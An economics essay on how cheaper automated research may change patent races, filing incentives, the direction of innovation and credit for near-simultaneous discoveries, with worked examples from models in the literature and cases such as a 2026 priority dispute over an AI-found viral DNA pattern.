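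In the random-arrival example, the chance that a given loser finishes within 18 months of the winner rose from 26% to 95% when discovery became ten times faster. Near ties should therefore become more common with automated research, even if no more firms take part, so a sharp rise in the measured share of patents in races would not by itself prove that more firms are racing.

Firms that win a patent race do 14% more follow-up innovation, and losers are almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. Losers who continue have to find technical routes around the winner's patent. The 14% is probably not all a gain to society, because the loser might otherwise have done some of that work.

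Firms in fields with frequent races patent 53% more than other firms and seem to patent in smaller steps. Racing may not be the cause, since a field full of promising ideas would attract both more patents and more rivals. But we would expect smaller steps if firms feared that a rival would file first. Hopenhayn and Squintani made this argument in an earlier article, in which competition leads firms to patent too soon and cut their research short.

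### Why racers choose quick targets

So far every firm has raced for the same invention, but firms also choose which race to join. Suppose two inventions are worth $100 million each. One firm alone would take six months on average to find the quick one and five years to find the slow one. If three firms each choose one to pursue, two choose the quick invention, and each of them expects $49 million. If either switched to the slow one, it would be competing with the third firm and would expect only $44 million.

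The opposite split would be better for society, with one firm on the quick invention and two on the slow one. A second firm brings the quick invention forward by three months and the slow one by two and a half years. The opposite split would be worth $186 million in total, compared with $179 million for the split the firms choose. The difference would be smaller if the loser of the quick race then moved to the slow invention. Renting an AI model makes that easy, but the loser may pursue another quick invention instead.

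Hopenhayn and Squintani show that this bias is general. Even when inventors receive the full social value of what they find, too many researchers crowd into "hot" problems, which may be valuable, easy or cheap to work on. For one assumed spread of problem values, the best allocation of researchers was worth up to 20% more than the market's. Two further losses, which they think may be much larger, arise when researchers can move between problems. Each time a race ends, the losers bear the cost of switching to another problem. Firms also ignore the benefit of leaving a good problem for others to solve later, so the good problems run out too soon.

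Patents cannot correct this because they cover only solved problems, and nobody owns the open ones. Bryan and Lemus (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *The direction of innovation*. In their model, firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and a policy can fix this only if it takes account of the inventions that firms could have made but did not. Ordinary patents and prizes do not, because they reward only inventions that exist.

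Automated research helps much more with problems that have a clear target and a quick test. Many competitors will pursue these problems, even if slower ones matter more.

Cheaper research also makes the bias worse by bringing in more firms. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give machine-learning breakthroughs in drug discovery as an example of a change that could do this. They consider a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6, where finding either one halves the value of the other. Finding the vaccine and then the treatment is worth 10 + 3 = 13, while the reverse order is worth 6 + 5 = 11, so the vaccine should come first.

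Suppose a firm needs two years on average to find the vaccine and one year to find the treatment. With a 5% discount rate, a single firm starts with the vaccine, and two firms can both do so without either wanting to switch. With three firms, one gains by switching to the treatment. Each firm has only a one-in-three chance of making the second invention, so it cares more about winning something soon, and the treatment returns 6 per year of effort, compared with 5 for the vaccine. Each additional firm strengthens the incentive to switch.

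The economists estimated the size of the distortion from the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments offered large subsidies. In the allocation that would have been best for society, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Most of the vaccine gap came from vaccine makers capturing too little of the benefit of their inventions, and racing was the smaller cause. When the economists assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions, only 10.2% of the gap remained.

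A general increase in rewards would not help, because it attracts more firms. Bryan and colleagues favour raising the reward specifically for the slow project, for example by promising to buy a vaccine in advance, or letting competitors form joint research ventures.

### Nearby and distant ideas

Targets that researchers can reach quickly often bring small improvements, and AI might change that by helping researchers combine ideas from unrelated fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models the choice between combining closely related ideas and distant ones. In the model, distant combinations fail more often but bring a larger advance when they work, and a successful inventor keeps a monopoly until somebody makes the next advance. When AI performs a larger share of research tasks, all combinations become easier, and distant ones by the largest proportion.

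In the model, automation leads firms towards more distant ideas only up to a point, because a distant combination also opens more opportunities for other researchers, who use them to replace the inventor sooner. Automation strengthens this threat by making competitors faster and drawing in new ones. In the baseline simulation, firms aim for more distant combinations until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, and then turn back towards nearby ones. When distant advances create larger opportunities and new firms crowd each other less, the turning point comes at about 25%.

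In the baseline simulation, knowledge still grows faster as automation increases, because advances come often enough to make up for their small size. In the other simulation, growth peaks when AI performs about 70% of the tasks and then slows. The economists also show that, with the amount of research held fixed, society would gain from somewhat more distant combinations whenever an advance multiplies the stock of knowledge by less than about 2.7, which should cover nearly all inventions.

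The economists chose the parameters that determine the turning points rather than estimating them from data, so the turning points do not predict when real firms will change direction. The model also reduces to its simplest case, in which automation always favours distant ideas, if those ideas do not open more opportunities than nearby ones. Joshua Gans, whose work Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, finds nearly the opposite pattern. In his models, limited AI favours work in well-understood areas, and only very capable AI leads scientists towards novel research.

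Evidence on how AI affects the direction of research is also mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and co-workers, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shifted basic research towards proteins whose structures were previously unknown. Neither study isolates the effect of the fear of replacement that drives the model.

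Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger and longer-lasting protection may encourage more ambitious research. In their model, however, an inventor's monopoly ends when someone invents a better product, so a longer patent term wouldn't extend it. Broader patents might, but they would also make it harder for others to build the next advance.

### Fees that favour harder projects

Raising the cost of getting a patent can change which inventions firms pursue. Llambias and Murphy (2026), in *Research Races*, model two firms that can work on small improvements, which need one breakthrough each, or compete for a radical invention that needs two. A firm pays a fixed cost, including patent fees, regulatory approval and marketing, whenever it brings a result to market. A firm that waits until it has both breakthroughs pays this cost only once.

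Suppose each small improvement is worth $5 million and each half of the radical invention is worth $6 million. With a fixed cost of $1 million per invention, two small improvements earn $8 million and the radical invention earns $11 million. If a firm thinks it has more than a 27% chance of losing the radical race and getting nothing, it prefers the small improvements. When the fixed cost rises to $4 million, the small improvements earn $2 million and the radical invention earns $8 million. The firm now enters the radical race unless it thinks its chance of losing exceeds 75%.

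Higher fees also discourage firms from patenting the first breakthrough on its own. In the model, an early patent lets the other firm build on the idea, but it can also end research on the radical invention if the second half is not valuable enough to pursue.

However, higher fees reduce research spending on every project the firm would have pursued anyway, and each firm responds to its rival's cut by cutting its own spending further. The best fee for finishing the radical invention quickly is therefore zero when its second half is valuable and positive when that half earns the firm little, so no single fee suits all inventions.

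Llambias and Murphy find that cheaper research favours the radical invention too, which seems to contradict the result of Bryan and colleagues. The results differ because Llambias and Murphy keep the number of firms at two, so lower costs let the same firms try harder. In the model of Bryan and colleagues, lower costs bring in more firms, which gives each firm more reason to take a quick win. Cheap automated research is more likely to encourage ambitious projects in fields that few firms can enter, such as those that depend on private data or specialised laboratories.

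In this two-firm model, automated research favors the radical project when it lowers the cost of invention. A lower cost of bringing results to market instead favors small improvements, because each becomes worth releasing on its own. Llambias and Murphy give the example of news publishing, where cheap digital distribution made quick stories more attractive than long investigations. In software, AI lowers both costs, and the model alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

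## Being first to file or first to publish

A first-to-file rule gives the patent to the inventor who files first, while a first-to-invent rule gives it to the inventor who can prove the earliest date of invention. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) illustrates the difference with two biologists who discover the same gene-editing technique. Biologist A discovers it on 1 January, records it in a laboratory notebook and files on 10 May. Biologist B discovers it on 1 March and files on 10 April. A gets the patent under first-to-invent, with the notebook as evidence, and B gets it under first-to-file.

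The United States was the last country to give up first-to-invent. The America Invents Act introduced first-to-file for applications made on or after 16 March 2013, with an exception for inventors who publish. If A had published the technique on 1 February, A could still have won the American patent by filing within a year, even though B filed first. But publishing would have prevented A from getting a European patent, because Europe has no general grace period of this kind.

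The old first-to-invent rule was expensive to apply. Officials had to establish when each inventor had the idea, when the invention first worked, and whether the inventor had worked steadily in between. Miyagiwa (2007), in *First-to-invent versus first-to-file*, quotes an estimate that the average dispute cost more than $100,000. According to Abrams and Wagner (2013), in *Poisoning the Next Apple?*, the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Colleen Chien examined 100 disputes and found that the later filer won 43% of them, having invented first. Among all patents, the first to invent must file last much less often, since few people would pay for a dispute without good evidence of an earlier date.

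Defenders of the old first-to-invent rule argued that it protected small inventors, who take longer to prepare an application. Gerald Mossinghoff counted disputes between 1983 and 2004 and found almost no net effect. Small inventors and firms won 286 times after filing second and lost 289 times after filing first. But these counts cover only inventors who ended up in a dispute, so they don't show how many would give up on a patent if they had to hurry.

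### Canada's earlier switch

Canada switched to first-to-file on 1 October 1989. Abrams and Wagner compared it with the United States, which then still used first-to-invent, using about 163,000 Canadian and 890,000 American patents on applications filed between 1984 and 1993. After the switch, individuals' share of patents fell from 10.8% to 8.3% in Canada and from 17.3% to 16.4% in the United States. Canada's fall was 1.5 percentage points larger, which is about 14% of individuals' earlier share there.

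The same Canadian law introduced annual renewal fees and let applicants postpone examination for years. The fees probably burden individuals more than large companies, so they may explain part of the fall. Abrams and Wagner ran further tests and still attribute the fall to the priority rule, but they raise the same objection to another study of the switch, *Does it Matter Who Has the Right to Patent* (Lo and Sutthiphisal, 2009). That study found that the switch did not increase Canadian research or overall patenting, and that it moved ownership from independent inventors and small businesses towards large corporations. Both studies found that individual inventors lost ground, but neither fully separates the effect of the rule from that of the fees.

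Individuals are slower to file partly because drafting an application is expensive. Abrams and Wagner cite a 2009 survey that put the price at $7,000 to $12,000, while large companies often have patent lawyers on staff. AI systems that draft applications could narrow this gap, unless large companies use the same systems to file on everything they find.

### Improving an invention or filing it now

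An inventor with a rough version of an invention can file at once or take time to improve it. In Miyagiwa's model, two firms face this choice. A patent is worth m on the rough version and M on the improved one, and a patent on the rough version rules out a separate patent on the improvement. While one firm spends a period improving its invention, the other makes the same discovery with probability p. Under first-to-file, a firm improves the invention only if

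(1 − p) × M ≥ m

Suppose a patent on the improved invention is worth M = $100 million and a patent on the rough version is worth m = $60 million. The firm improves its invention if the rival's chance of discovery is 40% or less, and otherwise files the rough version. Under first-to-invent, both firms always make the improvement, because a later inventor cannot take the patent by filing sooner. They also spend more on discovery, since they expect a more valuable patent.

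Miyagiwa (2015), in *The 2011 America Invents Act*, concludes that first-to-invent is "weakly" better for innovation, meaning that it encourages at least as much research as first-to-file and sometimes more. This advantage is narrow because more research spending is not always better when firms are duplicating each other's work. Under first-to-invent, the rival also keeps searching while the discoverer improves the invention in secret. The 2007 model also omits the cost of disputes, which is where first-to-file saves the most.

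In an older model by Suzanne Scotchmer and Jerry Green, first-to-file is the better rule for inventions that take two steps. Firms patent the first step so that nobody else can claim it, and the published patent lets both firms work on the second. Miyagiwa and Ohno show in *International harmonization of the patent-issuing rules* (2015) that this result can reverse if firms choose how hard to search for the first step.

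Automated research affects the choice by changing p. Suppose improving the invention takes six months. A rival that would need five years on average to make the discovery has a 10% chance of making it in that time, so the firm improves its invention. If the rival needs only six months on average, its chance is 63% and the firm files at once. Ten slow rivals pose the same threat as one fast rival, so lower entry costs also make firms file sooner. But if improving the invention also becomes ten times faster, the fast rival's chance falls back to 10%. Firms are therefore most likely to file rough versions where AI speeds up discovery but people still have to test the invention in a laboratory. Software firms may be able to both discover and test quickly.

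### When stronger patents delay filing

Stronger patents can make firms file later, as Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) show in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*. In their model, an invention becomes more valuable the longer a firm works on it, though at a slowing rate. Stronger patents raise both the reward for filing now and the reward for filing a better invention later. Firms file later if the value of waiting rises more.

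Which effect is larger depends on how many firms compete and how often they leave the field after a race. A firm that expects to leave gains little from later inventions that build on its own, so it tends to wait too long to file, and stronger patents can lengthen the delay. Where many firms compete and few leave, firms file too early because they fear losing the race, and stronger patents can make them file even earlier. Weak patents are best in both cases. Strong patents are best only between these extremes, where they lead firms to do more research before filing.

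Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s and found that the best research time was 43% longer than the time firms took. Weaker patents that left room for only two of the four competitors would have raised welfare by 46%. Weakening patents without driving anyone out would have raised it by only 5%, so nearly all the gain comes from a less crowded race. These estimates depend on how fast a seed's value grows during research, which they could not observe and set to match other data. Automated research makes this remedy harder to use, because firms with low costs can afford to stay in the race even if patents are weak.

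### Filing earlier also means expiring earlier

Because the patent term runs from filing, an inventor who files three years sooner also loses the exclusive right three years sooner. *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* (Duffy, 2004) therefore describes a patent race as a race to have the rights expire earlier. This competition limits the winner's monopoly profits and leaves more of the invention's value to buyers.

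Suppose firms can already work out how to make a product that nobody will want until 2045, and the firm that patents it needs six years of exclusive sales to cover its costs. A firm without rivals would file in 2045 and keep the market to itself until 2065. Competing firms would try to file before one another until the filing date reached 2031, the earliest at which the winner could still cover its costs. The patent would then expire in 2051, and buyers would get competitive prices 14 years sooner. If automated research cut costs enough for one year of exclusive sales to cover them, firms would file in 2026 and the patent would expire in 2046. Rivalry would therefore shorten effective exclusivity as inventing became cheaper, without any change to the 20-year minimum patent term in the TRIPS agreement.

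This is a good argument for first-to-file, because an inventor who can prove priority with a notebook has less reason to hurry. The argument is strongest where firms can foresee an invention long before its market exists. If a new AI model suddenly makes an invention possible and buyers already want it, adding another firm to the race barely changes the patent's expiry date. In the fast race described earlier, the fifth firm brought the invention forward by nine days. Buyers of the small drug used to work out the best patent term save $14 million a year once the patent ends, so nine days are worth about $350,000.

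Duffy's argument also depends on the filer bearing the cost of the invention. When an application costs $10,000 and trials cost $80 million, a firm can file on a compound early with no plan to test it. By the time someone wants to pay for the trials, the remaining patent term may be too short to recover the cost.

### Rivals who finish within days

In the random-arrival model, the average gap between the winner and the runner-up is 1 ÷ ((n − 1)λ) years, where n is the number of firms and λ is each firm's yearly rate of discovery. With five firms that would each take five years on average alone, the gap is 15 months. If discovery becomes ten times faster, the gap shrinks to about six and a half weeks. With 50 firms working at that faster rate, it is less than four days.

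When rivals make the same discovery only weeks apart, the second to discover it can easily file first by drafting faster. Suppose one firm needs eight weeks to turn a discovery into an application and its only rival needs two. If the slower drafter makes the discovery first, it still loses the patent if the rival makes it within the next six weeks. The chance of losing this way is 2% if the rival takes five years on average to make the discovery, 21% if it takes six months, and 90% if it takes 18 days. So as discovery gets faster, the first firm to file is less likely to have been the first to invent.

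Going back to first-to-invent wouldn't solve this problem. Invention dates would be just as close together, though AI systems keep dated records that are easier to check than a notebook. Courts would also have to decide which date counted if a model listed the winning compound in January among 10,000 others and a chemist picked it out in March. American law requires a person to conceive the invention, which points to March. A rival whose chemist picked the compound from a similar list in February would then win.

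The filing date is the simplest way to choose between two applicants. But a one-day lead is almost no evidence of who contributed more, and under first-to-file the earlier applicant still gets 20 years of exclusive rights. Near ties are more useful as evidence that the invention was obvious. Examiners can see applications before publication, so a patent office could count how many applicants claimed the same thing in the same month. Miyagiwa notes that when two people file for the same invention on the same day in Japan, the patent office asks them to negotiate and file again under one name.

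### Filing before an invention works

Applicants don't have to build an invention before they file. The application must describe it well enough for a skilled person to make it, and American applications may include predicted results. Rinehart's *Patents as Escalators* describes high-technology companies that seek patents early in a project, before deciding whether to continue the research or sell the result. American inventors can also file a provisional application, which is much simpler and preserves their filing date for a year.

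Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 new materials, ten of which work, and a patent on each of those ten is worth $5 million. Testing takes four months. A firm that waits for the results files ten applications. Filing on all 1,000 before testing adds 990 useless applications, which cost $9.9 million at $10,000 each, but protects patents worth $50 million. Filing before testing is worthwhile if a rival has more than a 20% chance of claiming the materials in those four months. A rival that needs five years on average to find them has a 6% chance, and one that needs six months has a 49% chance. The firm would therefore wait for the results if it faced the slower rival, but file all 1,000 applications if it faced the faster one.

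The patent office, which already has a backlog, then has to read 100 times as much. The simplest correction is to require test results before filing, though this leaves the firm exposed to rivals during the four months. If every applicant had to wait for tests, none would lose priority by waiting, but the firm with the fastest laboratory would usually get the patent.

### Publishing to block a patent

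A firm that expects to lose a patent race can try to stop anyone from winning it by publishing something close enough to the invention that it may no longer count as new when a rival files. Under first-to-file, this works until the day the rival files, whereas under first-to-invent the publication had to come before the rival's invention date.

Valentine and colleagues studied whether American companies did more of this after the law changed. They classed a company as a laggard in a field if that field made up an unusually small share of its patents compared with other firms in the field. IBM, for example, was a laggard in aircraft, which accounted for 0.004% of its patents against 9.4% of Boeing's. They compared each firm's laggard fields with its other fields, and with the same fields at rival firms, between 2008 and 2015. After the reform, firms filed fewer patents and published more scientific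 papers in their laggard fields. Rivals in those fields had more applications rejected as old or obvious than other firms did.

The effect was larger among firms short of money and among those that had rarely filed abroad, where first-to-file was already the rule. This pattern is evidence that the new law caused the change. But the study infers the motive from the timing, and a company that gives up on patenting in a field may publish its remaining work for other reasons, such as letting its scientists build a reputation.

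These companies still had to do research before they could publish it, but AI systems can describe inventions that nobody has tried. If a description costs $1, a firm could publish 100,000 of them for the price of about ten patent applications. Many would fail as a defence, because a publication has to tell a skilled person how to make the invention. The ones that succeeded would prevent some windfall patents in software, but in medicine they could leave nobody willing to pay for trials.

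Inventors cannot know what somebody else's AI system will publish next week. This makes it riskier to wait before filing, just as an extra competitor would, even if the publisher does not want a patent. More inventors would therefore file rough versions of their inventions.

### Speed and quality in science

Scientists compete for credit, which mostly goes to the first to publish a result. They face much the same choice as Miyagiwa's firms, because careful work takes time and a rival may publish first.

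In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested how racing to be first affects the quality of research. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins that includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. They predicted each structure's importance from information available before it was solved. Structures with higher predicted importance attracted more competing teams, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

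Important proteins may have lower-quality structures simply because they are harder to study. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, and found a weaker link between importance and lower quality. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been just as strong. The results therefore suggest that competition does the most harm to problems where quality matters most.

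Automated research increases the risk of losing to a rival, but in some fields it makes checking easier. Mathematicians who hurry can have a computer check their proofs, though the paper may explain the proof badly, or its author may not fully understand it. Laboratory results can't be checked this way, and the incentive to cut corners on them is likely to grow.

### The Copenhagen dispute

A 2026 dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to establish who was first. In September, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an unusual DNA pattern in viruses, part of a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for gene editing. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team (Hunt,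 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He says his unpublished doctoral work described the pattern first (Recul, 2026, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*).

The Copenhagen team had also been sharing its research with Claude, the scientist told The Irish Times in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

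Anthropic has the better claim if credit goes to the first to publish, and Mestre does if it goes to the first to find, provided that the earlier work described the same pattern. A DNA pattern found in nature cannot be patented, but the same problem could arise with an invention. American law lets an inventor challenge an earlier patent application by showing that the applicant got the idea from the inventor. If the idea could only have reached the applicant through an AI company's servers, the company holds nearly all the evidence.

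AI developers increasingly compete with their customers to make discoveries. A scientist who develops an unpublished idea with a model run by one of these developers has to trust the developer's account of what happened to the idea. Researchers who don't trust that account can keep their best ideas away from the model, which slows their work, or publish before the work is ready.

### Limits on how many papers count

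AI has also made it much easier to write a paper that claims a result first. The theoretical computer scientist Feige (2026) says in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more common. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in the field, showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

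STOC had already introduced experimental rules to limit the number of submissions. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Submissions doubled anyway, probably because a limit per author does little when many more people can write a competitive paper. The video requirement may be more effective, since every video takes some of a person's time and exposes authors who cannot explain their own proof.

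ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, but anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one. This restricts newcomers most, including those who would use AI to submit in bulk and honest students with two good results.

Conference limits don't affect how many papers a researcher can post elsewhere, and job candidates benefit from a long list. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

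Suppose a candidate can write either one quick paper a month, each worth one point to a committee, or one thorough paper every four months, each worth three. If every paper counts, a year of quick papers earns 12 points and a year of thorough ones earns nine. If only the best three count, the quick papers earn three points and the thorough ones still earn nine. The candidate would then choose thorough work as long as the chance of losing credit for each paper to a faster rival was below two in three.

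The proposal would treat candidates unequally because it does not limit papers from before July 2026. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2024 could show a long list of earlier papers as well as three recent works, while a student who began in 2026 could show only three works.

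## Whether the first inventor should take the whole reward

Near ties make a winner-take-all rule look harsh. If two firms find the same compound a week apart, whichever files first gets the patent, and the other may not sell the compound it found for itself. Economists and lawyers have proposed several ways to share the reward:

- A prior user right lets a firm go on using an invention that it was already using when another firm filed for the patent.
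- An independent-invention defence protects any firm that made the invention without copying, even if it finished after the first firm had filed.
- A runner-up patent gives a share of the patent to anyone who makes the same invention within a set time of the first inventor.
- A split prize divides a sum of money among several contestants instead of paying it all to the best one.

Copyright and trade-secret law forbid copying but allow independent creation, whereas patents can be enforced against independent inventors. American law has also given little help to prior users, who were using an invention before someone else filed to patent it. When Shapiro reviewed the rules in *Prior User Rights* (2005), the American defence covered only business methods, while European law was far more generous. A 2011 reform extended the American defence to every field, but it still requires at least a year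 of commercial use before the patent holder filed. When rivals finish weeks apart, almost no loser can meet that condition.

### What the inventor gives up

Shapiro treats nearly simultaneous inventions as simultaneous, which makes a prior user right and an independent-invention defence equivalent. Suppose a monopoly on an invention is worth $100 million over the life of the patent. If two firms sell the product, competition lowers the price and each earns $35 million. Two firms look for the invention, and each succeeds with probability q, whatever happens to the other. Under winner-take-all, a fair draw decides who gets the patent if both succeed, so before costs each firm expects, in millions of dollars,

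q × [(1 − q) × 100 + q × 50]

If the law lets both firms sell, the 50 becomes 35.

| Each firm's chance of success | Chance that both succeed | Expected reward, winner-take-all | Expected reward, both may sell | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | $18.0 million | $17.4 million | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | $37.5 million | $33.8 million | 10% |
| 90% | 81% | $49.5 million | $37.4 million | 25% |

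The choice of rule has little effect when discovery is unlikely and a large effect when it is nearly certain. Automated research makes discovery more likely in some fields, moving them from the top row towards the bottom one.

A smaller reward can still be enough to justify the search if costs have fallen too. A firm with a 90% chance of success expects $37.4 million even when it may have to share the reward, about twice what it could expect under winner-take-all when its chance was 20%. If the search used to cost $15 million and now costs $3 million, the firm's expected profit has risen from $3 million under winner-take-all to $34 million under sharing.

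The cost of trials changes whether the first inventor should take the whole reward. Suppose each firm must spend $40 million on trials after it finds a compound. A lone seller would make $60 million, but two sellers would together spend $80 million to earn $70 million. One of them should drop out, but if both found the compound at the same time, neither has an obvious reason to be the one that does. Sharing the reward could then leave both with a loss or make both hesitate to start trials.

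### Lower prices and fewer racers

Sharing the reward clearly benefits buyers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopoly in the example causes $50 million of deadweight loss. Two sellers who earn $70 million between them cause only about $10 million, so the deadweight loss per dollar of profit falls from 50 cents to about 15 cents.

Shapiro proves that, if governments have already set the best patent term, stronger prior user rights benefit society exactly when deadweight loss per dollar of profit is higher under monopoly than with two sellers. This is because a longer patent can make up for the profit firms lose by sharing the market. If each firm has a 90% chance of success, making the patent a third longer restores each firm's expected reward, and expected deadweight loss over the whole patent is still less than half of what it is under winner-take-all. This works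 only if people still want the product after 26 years, so it would do nothing for software that goes out of date in five.

Sharing also changes what firms work on. Firms earn less than before when both succeed, so each has more reason to try an approach its rival is not trying, or to aim for a larger and harder market where the rival is less likely to succeed. Both changes would counteract tendencies that automated research may strengthen, because firms that rent the same model may get the same suggestions, and firms in a race favour quick targets. Shapiro finds that some prior user rights are always worthwhile on these grounds. Full rights are worthwhile if the second seller's profit, as a share of monopoly profit, is larger than the proportional gain to society from having a second seller. In the example, these are 35% and about 27%. The condition can fail if the two sellers undercut each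 other until neither makes a profit.

Shapiro's model has two firms, but Maurer and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Independent Invention Defence in Intellectual Property*, let any number of firms join the race. In the earlier race for a $100 million patent, five firms entered when entry cost $20 million each, and fifty when it cost $2 million. An independent-invention defence makes a crowded race less attractive because every firm that succeeds must then compete with the others. In the model, with straight-line demand, three sellers would earn $25 million each and four would earn $16 million each. Only three firms therefore enter when entry costs $20 million, and they spend $60 million in total instead of $100 million. When entry costs $2 million, 13 firms enter and spend $26 million. Compared with a monopoly, the gap between the price and the cost of production falls by half with three sellers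 and by 86% with 13, so sharing does more good as research gets cheaper.

The defence can lower prices even if only one firm has made the invention. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that a patent holder who fears independent inventors can deter them by licensing other firms, because entering a market with several sellers is not worth the cost. If repeating the research costs $20 million, the patent holder in the example would license two firms and keep about $81 million. If repeating it costs $2 million, the patent holder would license 12 firms and keep about $28 million, which is still 14 times the cost of the research. The patent holder has its own reasons to match the price to the cost of the research, so no regulator has to find out that cost.

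Shapiro also argues that when two firms make the same invention independently, it was probably cheap to make compared with what it earns, so the usual patent was probably too generous. A sharing rule reduces the reward only for these inventions. A stricter obviousness test has the same aim, but the sharing rule relies on what rivals actually did instead of an examiner's guess about a hypothetical user of AI.

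### When firms would rather come second

Licensing protects the first inventor only if repeating the research costs nearly as much as doing it the first time. Suppose the original research cost $60 million and a rival could repeat it for $2 million. The patent holder would have to license 12 firms to keep rivals out, which would bring in $28 million. That would leave a loss of $32 million, so every firm would prefer to let another go first.

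Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) argue in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races* that sharing the reward can turn a race into a waiting game and lead firms to repeat research that somebody has already done. In a model with both effects, winner-take-all is better than sharing in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

In *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently* (2011), Denicolò and Franzoni call the loser's share a "consolation prize". A firm's incentive to hurry depends on how much more it earns by winning than by losing. Under winner-take-all, that difference is $100 million in the two-firm example. If the loser may sell the product too, but the winner has the market to itself for the first fifth of the patent's life, the winner earns $48 million and the loser $28 million, a difference of only $20 million. Tests that compare deadweight loss with total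 profit do not account for this effect, and Denicolò and Franzoni conclude that earlier results in favour of sharing need qualifying.

How much this matters depends on the value of speed. In the fast race described earlier, an extra firm brought the invention forward by only days, so society loses very little there if firms hurry less.

Deliberate duplication can also be worth its cost. A firm that learns it has lost the race would normally stop, but with an independent-invention defence it may spend another $10 million to finish, because second place is worth $35 million. In the straight-line example, a second seller is worth about $40 million to society, so the $10 million is well spent if there is no cheaper way to get one. A licence would have brought the same competition without the extra research.

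Uncertain demand is another reason for firms to wait. In Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel's *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (2019), firms hold back when demand is growing fast and unpredictably, and the best policy then keeps the cost of imitation above a certain minimum. When demand is steadier and firms would otherwise imitate too much, the best policy makes imitation expensive enough that firms race to be first, and sometimes so expensive that the winner takes everything. Because the model concerns imitators, who usually pay less than independent inventors, it supports strong protection against copying more than it supports excluding a rival who made the same invention independently.

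Hopenhayn and Mitchell (2011), in *Rewarding Duopoly Innovators*, find that when the same two firms compete repeatedly, the best scheme gives growing protection to a firm that keeps succeeding, until the other firm gets almost nothing. A promise of future exclusivity is efficient because it can reward several inventions at once. But the model assumes that monopoly prices do no harm, so it leaves out the main argument for sharing the reward.

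### Who counts as an independent inventor

Automated research probably makes an invention much cheaper to repeat once the first inventor has published it. Rivals learn from the patent that the invention is possible and what it does, and AI systems are much better at problems with a clear target. Before publication, a rival has no such help and pays about as much as the first inventor did. A sensible defence for independent inventors would therefore end when the patent application becomes public.

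Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, proposes a defence only for people who made the invention before they received notice, actual or presumed, that somebody else had made it. The first inventor would then have a reason to publish at once instead of keeping the application secret for 18 months, and rivals would stop their own searches sooner. Vermont accepts that the defence reduces the reward for inventions that several people are likely to make, but argues that enough incentive would remain.

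In *Runner-up Patents*, Henry (2010) proposes a fixed period during which later inventors may share the patent. Henry finds that this raises welfare under very general conditions, and suggests that governments choose the length of the period together with the length and breadth of the patent. A six-month period would leave slow, difficult inventions almost fully protected, because few rivals would finish in time, but most patents on quick inventions would be shared.

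Either rule needs proof that the second inventor did not copy. Software companies have long used "clean rooms", in which engineers work from a description of what a product should do, without access to a competitor's design. Maurer and Scotchmer propose the same method for patents. An AI model makes a good clean room if its developer finished training it before the first inventor published, because its training data cannot include the patent. A model trained afterwards may have learned from the patent, and nobody can remove that knowledge. The logs of a rented model would show when it produced the invention, but its developer holds some of those logs and may be a competitor.

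Sharing may also encourage secrecy, because a firm that can keep using its invention after somebody else patents it has less need to file. Shapiro calls this the main drawback of prior user rights, but doubts that patents spread much knowledge in industries where companies tell their engineers not to read them because knowing about a patent can increase the damages for infringing it. Henry's and Vermont's rules create less of a secrecy problem than a prior user right does. They protect firms that finish shortly after the first inventor, and these firms usually have not had time to build a business on a secret.

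### How much second place pays in science

Scientists often describe competition for credit as winner-take-all. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this with the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures. Teams usually deposit a structure at about the time they submit their paper, and the archive keeps it secret until publication, typically two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams deposited structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before either could see the other's work. The winner was the team whose structure became public first. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

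In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

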